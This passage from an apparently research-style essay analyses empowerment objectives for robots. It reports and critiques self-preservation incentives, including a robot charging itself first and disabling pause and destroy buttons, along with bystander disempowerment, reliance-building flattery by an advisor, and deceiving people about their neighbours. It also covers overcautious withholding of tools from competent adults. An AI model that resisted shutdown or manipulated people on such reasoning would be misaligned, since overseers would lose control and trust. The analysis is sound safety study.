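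A small example shows how self-preservation could emerge. Suppose a person has 2.32 bits of empowerment alone and 3.32 bits with a robot's help, as with the robot that responds to a raised hand. The robot has an hour of power left, and letting its battery run flat would permanently ruin the robot. Charging takes an hour, during which the robot can't help. The table adds up the person's empowerment hour by hour.

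| Hours counted | Help now, then fail | Charge first, then help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 5.64 | 5.64 |
| 3 | 7.96 | 8.96 |
| 8 | 19.56 | 25.56 |

With a horizon of three hours or more, the robot charges first, even though the calculation doesn't include its own empowerment. If a replacement is due in an hour, the robot has no reason to save itself and will keep helping until it fails. A servant robot ought to treat its own survival this way, and a fixed weight on robot empowerment wouldn't produce this behavior.

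The transfer-empowerment half of the conjecture needs only a weaker assumption. The robot that responds to a raised hand increases human empowerment within a single step, so a long horizon is unnecessary if the model of the person's senses includes the robot's effects.

For the scratch, however, the robot would have to predict the consequences, over years, of losing all robots. A year has 31.5 million one-second steps, and the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Salge and Polani acknowledge that long-term effects will require methods that work at several time scales.

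A long horizon alone can also miss temporary losses of empowerment. In a connected maze of 100 cells without noise, a person with enough time can reach every cell from any starting point, so their empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere. A robot that blocks a doorway for a minute doesn't change that number. To account for such losses, the robot has to add up scores over time, as in the table.

The conjecture also assumes that human empowerment is worth maximising over such periods. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives a reason to doubt this. Its toggle board gives more empowerment than the open rooms at every horizon, and the gap grows with the number of toggles. A robot that maximises human empowerment could therefore maintain itself well in order to keep the toggles working.

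Salge and Polani did not simulate the conjecture, and nobody seems to have published a direct test since. The nearest thing to evidence is a proof by Heitzig and Potham, whose objective counts only human power. In their model, a person has more power while the robot is active, and pressing a button would destroy the robot. For most settings of the model, the robot disables the button because its own destruction would permanently reduce the person's power. Salge and Polani had this mechanism in mind, but the proof uses individual power instead of empowerment, and the model assumes that the robot is useful.

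An objective that leaves out the robot's own power also doesn't limit that power. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and tells people its findings. If only the robot can understand some of the findings, it may gain more power than the people it is helping. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people gain power too.

Even if the conjecture is correct, it doesn't fully settle the scratch case, because one person is scratched and mostly other people benefit from the surviving robots. The trade-off between a person and robots thus becomes a trade-off between people, and Salge and Polani define human empowerment for only one person at a time.

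### When help for one person harms another

Assistants that empower people usually serve a single user, but homes and hospitals contain other people too. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how such assistants affect bystanders in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, the study mentioned earlier (also titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*). They built Disempower-Grid, a set of grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that tries to empower only the user.

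The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a star, and in two of the four example grids they must first touch a key. They can stand on the star at the same time, so both can succeed. Both are programs that plan a route to their goal. The assistant doesn't know the goals and learns by trial and error over 1.25 million steps. The user starts trapped in a corner by boxes that neither the user nor the bystander can move.

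Yang and colleagues compared four objectives for the assistant, all of which appeared in earlier work:

- an estimate of the user's empowerment
- the variance of the user's final positions, the substitute from *AvE*
- the number of states the user can reach
- the entropy of the user's final state

All four assume that the user moves at random. To estimate empowerment, the program tries each of the user's possible actions, lets everyone move randomly for the remaining steps, and calculates how much the user's final position reveals about that first action. The result is a lower bound on empowerment. Yang and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on effective empowerment, but this isn't true in general, because a user who always walks straight to the star has an effective empowerment of zero, while the estimate can be well above zero.

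To measure harm to the bystander, they compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random:

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

Here $J_B$ is the bystander's estimated empowerment, summed over time with later steps weighted less, then averaged over starting states. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Yang and colleagues also recorded how much reward the bystander earned.

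In all four example grids, the bystander lost influence under all four objectives, and the effects were statistically significant.

| What the assistant can do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Walk around, and push or pull a box next to it | It pushed a box that shut the bystander in a hallway, and never pulled it back |
| Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | It helped the user less, but harmed the bystander about as much |
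| Move any box without having a body | The bystander still lost influence, although the assistant could not stand in the way |
| Move any box, or freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

In the hallway case, the assistant could have helped the user equally well by stepping aside without pushing the box. It harmed the bystander only because its objective left out the bystander's influence. Ranking the bystander strictly below the user would help in exact ties like this one, but it would have the same weakness as ranking the three kinds of empowerment.

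The freezing is more worrying because the user's empowerment rose along with the harm to the bystander. The definition of empowerment suggests that this happens because a moving bystander can block the user and make the results of the user's actions less certain, while a frozen one is at least predictable. An empowerment-maximising robot avoids unpredictable people for the same reason, and has an incentive to hold them still instead if it can.

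### How often it happens

Yang and colleagues then created 110 variations of the first grid by moving the key and the goals. The assistant that maximised estimated empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96%). In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which prevented the assistant from pushing the box there. The assistant still disempowered the bystander when the user and the bystander wanted different things.

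The 96% figure is less general than it looks, because every variation had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and the assistant couldn't see the goals. Moving the goals changed where the two simulated people walked but hardly changed what the assistant was trying to do. The 110 variations are therefore closer to repeats of one test than to tests in 110 different houses.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed these layouts by hand and that the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one person can use at a time. They also say they trapped the user at the start to maximize the contrast, though the harm doesn't strictly depend on it. Real homes have many doors and narrow passages, but a real bystander would ask the robot to move the box, which the simulated ones couldn't do.

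A theorem in the study states when the harm must occur. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. If the trained assistant takes such actions $\eta$ more times than the reference assistant (with later ones counting for less), and everything else it does gives the bystander back at most $\epsilon$, then

$$D_B \ge \eta\,\delta_B - \epsilon$$

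If the assistant closes a hallway four extra times and each closure reduces the bystander's empowerment by 0.5 bits, the bystander loses 2 bits. If other effects restore at most 1 bit, the net loss is at least 1 bit. A designer can use this simple accounting to decide what to count, but not to predict how often a trained assistant will choose such actions.

### What protecting the bystander costs

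Yang and colleagues tested joint empowerment as a remedy, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. It worked better than the partial solution they expected. In the 106 variations where the original assistant did harm, the joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest.

Across the same 106 variations, the user earned significantly less reward with the joint assistant than with the original one, and the bystander earned significantly more. In one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people still did better with the joint assistant than with one that acted at random. The researchers doubt that the joint assistant counts as effective assistance if the robot is supposed to serve the user, but they also suggest that society might prefer it despite the user's loss.

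Limiting the assistant to pushing boxes reduced its help to the user and made the bystander hardly any safer. Joint empowerment would also be hard to extend to a crowd, because the assistant has to know what every bystander can do. Yang and colleagues propose combining empowerment with inferred goals or social norms, but they haven't tried it.

Joint empowerment has another weakness, which didn't show up in these grids. It adds together people's empowerment in bits, so a large gain for one person can outweigh another's complete loss. If an assistant raises the user's empowerment from 2 bits to 4 and cuts the bystander's from 1 bit to 0, the sum rises from 3 to 4.

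### Giving more weight to the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham designed their objective to refuse such a bargain. They start from individual power, which measures in bits how many goals a person can attain, and combine everyone's scores into aggregate power:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Here $I_h$ is the individual power of person $h$, and $\xi > 0$ sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. Each person's term in the sum shrinks as they gain power, and the robot tries to keep the sum small.

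| Individual power | Amount added, ξ = 1 | Amount added, ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |

With $\xi = 2$, raising the user's power from 2 bits to 4 while cutting the bystander's from 1 to 0 increases the total from 0.31 to 1.004. Aggregate power falls from 1.68 bits to just below zero, which strongly discourages the robot from making this trade.

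The same formula usually leads the robot to share resources equally. If it has 4 bits' worth of help to divide between two people who would otherwise have none, an equal split yields an aggregate of 3 bits, while giving everything to one person yields about zero. The robot favors one person when sharing would help neither. If two people each need a pair of crutches and the robot has only one pair, giving each person one crutch leaves both with no power and an aggregate of −1. Giving one person the pair provides that person with 3 bits and raises the aggregate to −0.02.

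A weakness of Heitzig and Potham's formula is that it gives a robot no reason to take turns helping people. Suppose two people both need the robot's arm at dinner, and it can help only one of them each evening. The formula treats everyone alike, so it gives the same score whichever person gets the help. It also adds up people's power at each moment before adding up those totals over time, so alternating scores no better than always helping the same person. Heitzig and Potham also describe the reverse order, which starts with each person's lifetime power and would favour taking turns. They chose the first order mainly for practical reasons, such as being able to compare one generation's power with another's.

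### Why some losses can't be offset

Heitzig and Potham again derive their formula from axioms. Some are easy to accept: the result should not depend on who holds the power, it should rise when anyone gains power, and adding an all-powerful person should not change it. Together with the condition that people whose power stays the same don't affect a comparison, these axioms imply that the robot must apply the same function to each person's score and add up the results.

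The next axiom says that the ranking of situations should not change if every goal took everybody slightly longer to reach. Such a delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, and only linear and exponential transformations preserve the ranking. Heitzig and Potham then require that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one count as an improvement, a requirement economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle. Only one kind of exponential satisfies it, and that kind has a ceiling of zero, so once a person's contribution to the sum is close to zero, further gains hardly count.

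Accepting both requirements therefore means accepting that some losses are too large for any gain to offset. Adding up the square roots of people's scores instead would also favour the less powerful and put no ceiling on gains, but a uniform delay could then change the ranking. Someone who finds the consequences of the two requirements too extreme should probably question the axiom about delays.

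Heitzig and Potham state as a corollary that gains in power for some people cannot always make up for another person's loss. Suppose four people have 1 bit of power each, enough to choose between two goals, and $\xi = 2$. Each person adds 0.25, so the total is 1 and aggregate power is zero. If the robot reduces one person to 0 bits, that person adds 1. The other three still add something, however powerful they become, so the total stays above 1 and aggregate power stays below zero.

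In general, this holds for gains to $k$ other people who start with 1 bit each whenever

$$k \le 2^{\xi}-1$$

With $\xi = 2$, the limit is three beneficiaries. With a fourth, there are five people with 1 bit each, which gives a total of 1.25, and the robot can accept one person's loss if the other four rise above 2 bits each. With 99 others, each would need to gain only about 0.02 bits.

### Minimal rights and blocked gains

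Heitzig and Potham admit that this degree of inequality aversion may seem extreme. They defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, which nobody may take away just because others would benefit. Most people would say that locking one care home resident in her room can't be justified by any amount of convenience for three others. A robot that adds up everyone's empowerment in bits could lock her in if the others gained more than she lost.

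Heitzig and Potham's approach also avoids the problem of the utility monster, an imaginary person who gets so much pleasure from every resource that adding up people's satisfaction would favor giving that person everything. Under their formula, the more power someone has, the less the robot gains by giving them more.

But the formula only partly matches the idea of a minimal right, because a right doesn't normally lapse when a fourth person stands to benefit. To protect someone's last bit against any gains to a million others who also have 1 bit each, $\xi$ would have to be about 20.

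The formula also protects far more than a minimum, because among people who start as equals it treats the tenth bit exactly like the first. Suppose four people have 10 bits each, which lets them choose among 1,024 goals. With $\xi = 2$, the robot can't reduce one of them to 9 bits, however much the other three would gain. That person would keep 512 goals, and few people would see that loss as a violation of basic rights.

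The stronger objection is that small losses to someone with very little power count for too much. A person who is certain to attain one goal and has a 27% chance of attaining another has 0.1 bits of individual power (with $\zeta = 2$). If $\xi = 2$, losing that 27% chance outweighs any possible gain to 132 other people who can each choose among 32 goals. Giving priority to the worst-off is reasonable, but this version would let one person's minor inconvenience block almost any improvement for a whole apartment building.

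A designer can soften this by choosing a smaller $\xi$, but that gives up the protection that motivated the formula. With $\xi = 0.5$ and two people who have 1 bit each, the robot could reduce one of them to zero bits if the other rose above about 2.5. Heitzig and Potham leave $\xi$ open, so somebody has to decide how much one person may lose for the sake of others. The formula makes that decision explicit, much as the choice of sensors makes a definition of harm explicit.

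A robot that maximises aggregate power may also neglect its buyer in favour of anyone less powerful. Heitzig and Potham therefore also suggest using the measure to limit a robot that otherwise assists its user. The robot could take an action only if it expected aggregate power to stay at or above its present level in the long run. This would suit the bystander problem, because the robot could free the user but not shut someone else in the hallway. The limit might still allow one person to lose power if others gained enough. Neither version has been tested realistically, and Heitzig and Potham say that tests with several agents and real people are crucially needed.

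### Who counts

The robot needs a list of people before it can add up their power. Heitzig and Potham expect that identifying who counts as human will be hard in very large settings, and that questions from population ethics will arise, such as how to compare groups of different sizes.

The list of people matters a great deal in their formula because every additional person lowers the aggregate. Two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate power of 5 bits. Adding a guest with 3 bits lowers it to 4.4, and adding a guest with no power lowers it to −0.04. In the second case, a robot could gain five bits either by helping the guest or by no longer counting them.

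Death raises the same problem. If the robot removes people from the sum when they die, the death of the least powerful person improves the robot's score. A designer could keep the dead on the list at 0 bits, but the robot would then have less reason to help the living. Raising two people from 1 bit each to 3 bits each normally adds 4 bits to aggregate power, but only 0.54 with one dead person on the list. A robot that favours higher-scoring actions without always choosing the highest will therefore respond less strongly.

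Comparing people also requires comparable lists of goals. Suppose two residents can do the same things, but the designer described one's hobbies in more detail, so the program lists 16 attainable goals for that resident and four for the other. They score 4 bits and 2 bits, so the robot will give more help to the second resident.

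## Granting, checking and withdrawing authority

People who live with a robot have to decide which choices to leave to it, and they need a way to take those choices back. Autonomy, authority and control are easily confused here. A robot has autonomy if it acts without asking, and authority if it has the right to decide. A person has control over a robot if they can stop or redirect it.

A care robot that turns a patient in bed every two hours is autonomous, but the nurse who sets the schedule has authority over it. A visitor can control the robot without authority by pulling out the plug, and a patient who has the authority to refuse the next turn has no control if they can't reach the call button.

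None of the three kinds of empowerment measures authority. Transfer empowerment from person to robot comes close to measuring control, but it is as high for a visitor as for a nurse if the robot responds to both the same way. A designer who wants the robot to treat them differently has to specify who may decide what.

### When stopping does harm

Salge and Polani object to relying on the off switch alone because it stops all the robot's motors, whatever the robot is doing. Suppose the care robot is holding a patient halfway between her bed and a chair when someone presses the switch. She falls if its arms go limp, or hangs in the air until somebody frees her if they lock. People still need an off switch that cuts the power, because it works even when the software has failed.

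Machine-safety standards cover how a machine comes to rest, but somebody still has to take over the patient. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. The machine can lose power at once, come to a controlled halt and then lose power, or halt with the power still on. An emergency stop, which a person triggers, has to end with the power off. Robots also have protective stops, which a sensor can trigger when someone comes too close. Some of these leave the motors powered so that an arm can hold its load.

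Robin Murphy and David Woods included this handover in the alternative to Asimov's laws they proposed in 2009. Under their version, a robot may protect itself only if it also transfers control smoothly to others. The care robot could meet this requirement by lowering the patient onto the bed, or by holding her until the nurse has taken her weight.

Research on adjustable autonomy is about systems that change how much they decide for themselves as the situation changes. Much of the difficulty is in timing these changes. If the care robot notices a wet floor halfway through the lift, it can ask the nurse whether to continue. Her judgement is probably better than the robot's, but she may be busy with someone else while the patient is getting tired. A sensible plan is to ask, wait for as long as holding the patient is safe, and then put the patient back on the bed if the nurse hasn't answered,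 since that is easy to reverse.

A robot that maximises the patient's empowerment would have a reason to follow this plan, since she would lose most of what she can do if she fell. It would have the same reason to ignore a stop command if it expected stopping to make her fall. Heitzig and Potham examine whether a robot that maximises their own measure of human power would still accept being stopped.

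### Asking before acting

They begin with an order that may be a mistake. A person wants the robot to do either A or B, and whichever it does is final. Each time the person speaks, they say the wrong thing with probability $\varepsilon$. The robot decides in advance that the person must state their choice $k$ times, once as an order and then $k-1$ times as confirmation. If the answers don't all agree, the procedure starts again. The person's capability to get what they want is then

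$$C_k=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^k-\varepsilon^k\right]}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount for each step of delay. With an error rate of 10% and a discount of 0.99, one confirmation is best:

| Confirmations | Right result in the end | Average number of steps | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 1.0 | 0.891 |
| One | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| Two | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

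The first confirmation removes most of the mistakes, and a second removes so few of the rest that it isn't worth the extra delay.

The best number of confirmations depends on the person and the task. If the person errs 1% of the time, the robot should obey at once, but at an error rate of 30% it should wait for two confirmations. At 48% the best number falls back to one, because the person often fails to confirm a correct order. If each step of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 10% instead of 1%, the robot should obey at once even when the person errs 10% of the time.

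Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot that maximises ordinary empowerment would have no incentive to ask, because its calculation leaves out human mistakes. Their measure has the advantage of including them, but the result depends on the narrow assumptions that there is one person with two options and that the robot counts only that person's power at the moment the procedure begins.

The formula also assumes that each mistake is independent of the one before, which is more accurate for slips of the tongue than for misunderstandings. A nurse who has misread a chart will confirm the wrong dose every time the robot asks. If all errors were of this kind, one confirmation would still leave 10% of results wrong and would add a step, so capability would fall from 0.891 to 0.882. The robot would help more by telling her that the dose is twice yesterday's.

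Today's language models differ widely in how readily they respond with clarifying questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models simulated requests that lacked crucial information and scored whether their responses asked for it. The average score was 24.2%, and twelve of the older models scored below 10%. Four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. A clarifying question differs slightly from a request for confirmation, but both leave the decision with the person for one more step.

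### Binding commitments

A person can plan better if they know how the robot will react. For example, a nurse can't leave to fetch a pillow unless she is sure the robot will keep holding the patient. The robot can give her that assurance by committing to hold still until she says "lower".

Heitzig and Potham prove that a robot that fully maximises their measure never does worse, and usually does better, by committing itself at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway. The proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might take any action it hasn't ruled out. It also assumes that the robot can make binding commitments, and that none of the person's goals are about whether it makes them.

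Such a commitment gives the person information but no new authority, because the robot commits only to its preferred policy. If that policy includes overriding the nurse in some situation, so will the commitment. She would at least know this in advance and could decide not to use the robot.

In practice, a robot can't explain every detail of a complicated policy. Heitzig and Potham therefore consider a robot with a few buttons, each of which it can label with one of its own policies. When the person presses a button, the robot is bound to that policy. To choose the labels, the robot would group the person's possible goals and find a policy that serves each group well. The person can then choose only among policies the robot has selected. A goal that fits none of the groups has no button, so the nurse would still need a way to give other orders.

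### Withholding dangerous tools

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to withhold the means of self-harm from anyone it predicts will probably use them. They expect it to be even less likely to provide the means to harm others, because their formula gives more weight to people with less power.

Their definitions make it possible to estimate how cautious the robot would be. In the simplest version, with one person, the robot tries to minimise the sum over time of

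$$2^{-\xi\eta I}$$

where $I$ is the person's power and $\xi$ the aversion to inequality between people, as before, and $\eta$ is a similar aversion to inequality between moments in time. Suppose someone has 3 bits of power, a sharp knife would add half a bit, and an injury would immediately and permanently reduce them to zero. A robot that simply averaged their power in bits would hand over the knife if the chance of injury was below 14%. With $\xi\eta = 1$, the limit is 4%, and with $\xi\eta = 2$, it is 0.8%.

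A designer might raise $\xi$ to protect bystanders and so also make the robot more protective of a user who is alone in the house. The formula has no term for the user's right to take a risk. A competent adult who wants to carve wood would have to persuade the robot that the odds of avoiding harm are good enough, although most people would say the decision belongs to the user.

### The pause button and the destroy button

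Heitzig and Potham prove that their robot would usually disable a button that destroys it. Their proof also covers a second button, which pauses the robot until the person unpauses it. The robot can enable or disable either button. The person has $y$ bits of power while the robot is active and a smaller number, $x$, while it isn't.

The buttons also add to the person's power, because the list of goals includes having the robot paused or running, and destroyed or intact. A working pause button adds one bit, and both buttons together add two. In the robot's model, at each step the person will choose to have it paused with probability $p$ and will destroy it with probability $q$. The robot always takes the action that maximises its objective.

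For most settings, the robot leaves the pause button enabled. Unlike destruction, a pause deprives the person of $y-x$ bits only briefly, and the extra option can outweigh that loss. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot allows pausing if $p$ is below about 1 in 11, and disables the destroy button unless $q$ is negligible.

The argument that permanent loss disempowers people has some merit. If someone can't get out of bed without the robot, one careless press of the button could leave them stranded for good. Many machines have a cover or a key to prevent such accidents. But the owner can open the cover or turn the key, whereas in this model the robot decides whether the button works.

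### Does the result hold up?

Nobody in the model ever has a good reason to press either button. The probabilities $p$ and $q$ are the same whether the robot is helping or has gone badly wrong, and the person always has more power while the robot is active. The model therefore leaves out the situation stop buttons are meant for, in which a person needs to stop a robot that has gone wrong.

The pause button is a fragile safeguard because the robot keeps it only if "the robot is paused" appears on a long list of goals. If the designer forgets to include that entry, the button adds nothing to the robot's objective, and any chance that somebody will press it gives the robot a reason to disable it.

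The pauses are also very short. Heitzig and Potham's equations imply that a paused robot resumes in the next step with probability $1-p$, so with $p$ at 1 in 11, the average pause lasts 1.1 steps. If engineers took the robot away for a long inspection, the loss would be closer to that from destroying it. In a simple approximation, the robot multiplies the power it provides by the share of time it spends paused, then compares the result with the one bit that the button adds. A robot that provides ten bits and spends half its time paused would calculate an average loss of five bits and disable the button.

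The proof also seems to contain a slip that makes the result look better than it is. According to Heitzig and Potham's definitions, a state in which the person has $y$ bits of power should contribute $2^{-\xi\eta y}$ to the sum the robot minimises. The proof uses $y^{-\xi\eta}$ instead, which changes much more slowly when $y$ is large. With the exponential, the robot keeps the pause button only if

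$$\gamma p < \frac{2^{\xi\eta}-1}{2^{\xi\eta(y-x)}-1}$$

The table shows how often people can pause the robot before it disables the button, for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\xi\eta = 1$.

| Power the robot adds | Limit on $p$, printed approximation | Limit on $p$, with the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | none | none |
| 2 bits | 51% | 34% |
| 3 bits | 34% | 14% |
| 5 bits | 20% | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 10% | 0.1% |

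The conclusion still holds for a robot that helps only a little. A robot that adds ten bits, and so multiplies the number of goals a person can attain by about a thousand, would disable the pause button if people used it more than about once in a thousand steps. Few household robots will be that useful, but a system that runs a hospital might be, so people could lose the ability to pause the machines they depend on most. Even with the correction, a robot that adds only one bit and that people pause 5% of the time would disable the destroy button once $q$ exceeds about 0.2% per step.

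The most serious problem is that $x$ and $y$ are the robot's own estimates. Suppose the robot estimates that it adds two bits to a woman's power, but it has misunderstood her and is actually preventing most of what she wants to do. It will calculate that its destruction would harm her, so it will disable the button. These errors don't cancel out over many cases, because people are most likely to want a robot destroyed when its model of their situation is wrong.

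Heitzig and Potham suggest that it might help to make the robot assume a small chance, at every step, of becoming permanently corrupted. After corruption, the calculation counts human power with a minus sign, as if the robot were working against people. This should give the robot a reason to prepare people for that possibility, perhaps by leaving the destroy button in working order. They don't repeat the button analysis with this change. A robot with a faulty model could also underestimate the risk of corruption, whereas a switch that it can't reach doesn't depend on its estimates.

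### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the group that introduced the assistance game, takes a different approach. In it, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether the person would want it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot assigns a 70% probability to the action being worth 10 to the person and a 30% probability to its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting for their decision has an expected value of 7, because they will allow the action when it is good and stop the robot when it is bad. This is 3 more than acting at once, so the robot has a reason not to disable its off switch.

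The advantage of waiting shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they make the wrong choice about whether to press 20% of the time, waiting is worth 5. At 30%, it is worth 4, the same as acting at once. In this example, with equal gains and losses, the robot waits only if it estimates that the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this reasoning to any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate what they want. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person makes mistakes, it can leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper concludes that developers shouldn't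 build such systems on machine-learning models that fail to account for uncertainty.

The robot in the off-switch game responds to a press because the press is evidence that the action was a bad idea. Heitzig and Potham's robot has no beliefs about what the person currently wants, so it learns nothing from a press, and it considers only how much power the person gains or loses. The off-switch game therefore better handles the central case, in which a person stops the robot because they know something it doesn't.

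But the robot's reason to wait disappears as it becomes more confident. After a thousand successful lifts, the care robot might estimate a 1% chance that the next one is a mistake. If it also estimates that the nurse presses the switch wrongly 2% of the time, it will calculate that it should proceed without waiting for her. It will be just as confident if what it learned from those lifts is wrong. The rejoinder about faulty models therefore applies to the off-switch game too, but only once the robot no longer treats its model as uncertain.

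### Corrigibility as a goal in its own right

An artificial agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it, pause it or shut it down. Heitzig and Potham hope that corrigibility will follow from an objective based on human power. In the off-switch game, it follows from the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants. In both cases, the robot accepts correction only when its calculations favour doing so.

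In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), Ram Potham and Max Harms argue instead that developers should train a model only for corrigibility. (Potham is an author of both proposals.) They suggest that developers could write a formal measure of corrigibility and reward a model for scoring well on it with simulated users, or collect human feedback specifically on whether the model empowers people and defers to them. Developers could also give the model a constitution solely about corrigibility, and have testers try to provoke disobedience. These are training plans, and they don't yet show that the resulting model would accept shutdown in a new situation.

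The button example is a good argument for this view. If accepting a stop is one consideration among many, a sufficiently useful robot will find that the others outweigh it. This can't happen when accepting a stop is the goal itself, but the robot then loses the protections that a broader objective provides. A purely corrigible robot needs to know whose corrections count, and it will carry out that person's bad decisions as readily as the good ones. It would not help the bystander whom an assistant shut in a hallway unless the user asked for the door to be opened.

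In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to avoid this choice by turning nearly any goal into a corrigible version. With an ordinary goal, a partly trained system can often score better by that goal if it resists further changes. Hudson has the system predict how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent updates without losing any reward. The system then treats that prediction as its reward and maximizes it one step at a time. Since this reward is already calculated as though no updates will happen, the system gains nothing by actually preventing them.

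According to Hudson, these goals perform as well as any corrigible goal can. They give the system a reason to allow overrides mid-action and to avoid deliberately modifying itself. The method produced corrigible behaviour in grid worlds, and in language models when Hudson applied it through the prompt.

Applied to human power, the method would remove the reason for disabling the destroy button. The robot would rate each action by how much power the person would have if nobody pressed the button, so the risk of a press would no longer count against leaving it enabled. The change would probably also remove a useful incentive to prepare people for the robot's absence, because the ratings would assume that the robot will always be there. Hudson did not test this combination, and a grid world is much simpler than a setting where a robot supports a patient's weight. The method also accepts corrections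 only through designated channels, so somebody still has to decide who may use them.

### Deciding in name only

A person can keep every formal right to decide and still lose most of their influence, if they simply do what the robot suggests. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI advisor that can't do anything except talk. The person follows its advice in a fraction $r$ of decisions and otherwise does what they would have done alone. That fraction changes over time:

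$$r_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,r_t + g(m)\,(1-r_t)$$

Here $g(m)$ measures how much the message $m$ builds reliance, for example through flattery, and $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades with disuse.

In each round, the advisor either gives the most helpful answer or sends a slightly less useful message that makes the person depend more on the advisor. Its reward is the person's approval, and people who rely on the advisor rate the same answer more highly. Building reliance therefore reduces approval now but increases it later.

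In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 and raises a new user's reliance by 0.01. Each later round brings an extra 0.01 of approval, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per round. In a session of 15 rounds, the gain over the remaining 14 is at most 0.097, so the best policy is always to answer honestly. In a session of 16 rounds, the gain can reach 0.102, and the best policy starts by building reliance. If the relationship never ends and reliance doesn't fade, the advisor keeps building reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice in about 47% of decisions.

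Adding one round changes the advisor's best behaviour, even though the advisor itself stays the same. An inspector who tested it only in short sessions would find nothing wrong. Checking how much each message could influence the person would not help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person already planned to do.

Oberman compares two safeguards that operate from outside the conversation. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much the advisor can take away from then on, but the advisor may still have an incentive to build reliance up to the cap. Wiping the advisor's memory often enough removes that incentive, but someone who trusts the advisor from the start, or comes to trust it within one session, can still follow its advice too closely. Neither safeguard undoes the effects of advice already taken, and both also limit good advice. Asking people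 to approve each suggestion doesn't work, because relying on the advisor makes them more likely to approve.

The model exaggerates trust in the advisor. The function $g$ is never negative, so bad advice can't reduce trust, whereas most people would become wary after a few serious mistakes. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans. But it ignores the loss of skills, too. Someone who has followed a robot's directions for a year may no longer know the way, and a memory wipe won't restore that knowledge.

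A robot that maximises human power would have different incentives from Oberman's approval-seeking advisor, but it could still mislead people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would make those people's goals harder to attain. For example, if two neighbours would each clear the shared path only if they expected the other to help, the robot could tell each that the other had already agreed. Both would get a clear path, but each would have decided on the basis of a lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other and what its own model predicts. This would discourage such deception, but the robot would then pass on its model's errors as truth.

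Few tests examine whether AI systems leave decisions with people. In one part of a benchmark by Sturgeon and colleagues, simulated users asked a model to make an important life decision for them, such as whether to quit a job. The users said they would act on the answer and gave reasons why the model should decide, such as stress. Models scored highly if they left the decision with the user.

| Developer | Average score for deferring |
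|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

The average over all 25 models was 39.2%. A typical reply expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway. Models from the same developer could differ greatly. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8%, for example, while its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are better evidence of how widely behaviour can vary than of how current systems behave.

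A low score isn't always a failure. A recommendation with good reasons may help the person who asked for it decide, and a refusal could leave them with less information. Another language model did the scoring. It agreed moderately well with human raters across the benchmark, but the raters often disagreed among themselves. Each test is also a single exchange, whereas in Oberman's model the harm comes from reliance that builds up over many exchanges. A better test would follow real people for months and then check how well they decide without the advisor.

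## Situations the designers did not foresee

People can correct or stop a robot only if they are there to do so. Salge and Polani also want a robot to act sensibly when nobody is supervising it and no rule covers what has happened.

One argument for empowerment is that it can guide a robot in situations its rules don't cover. A robot can compute empowerment whatever its body and surroundings, because the calculation needs only a set of actions, a set of sensor readings and a model that links them. Empowerment also gives every reachable state a number, so the robot can use it to rank actions even when it has no task and no rule applies.

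Suppose a bookcase falls across a hallway. If the robot's model predicts that the person can't climb over it, the bookcase acts as a wall. On the grid from the earlier examples, removing it raises the person's two-step empowerment from 3.17 bits to 3.70. The same calculation would apply to a stuck door or a snowdrift. The argument for empowerment is strongest for obstacles like these, because nobody has to list them in advance.

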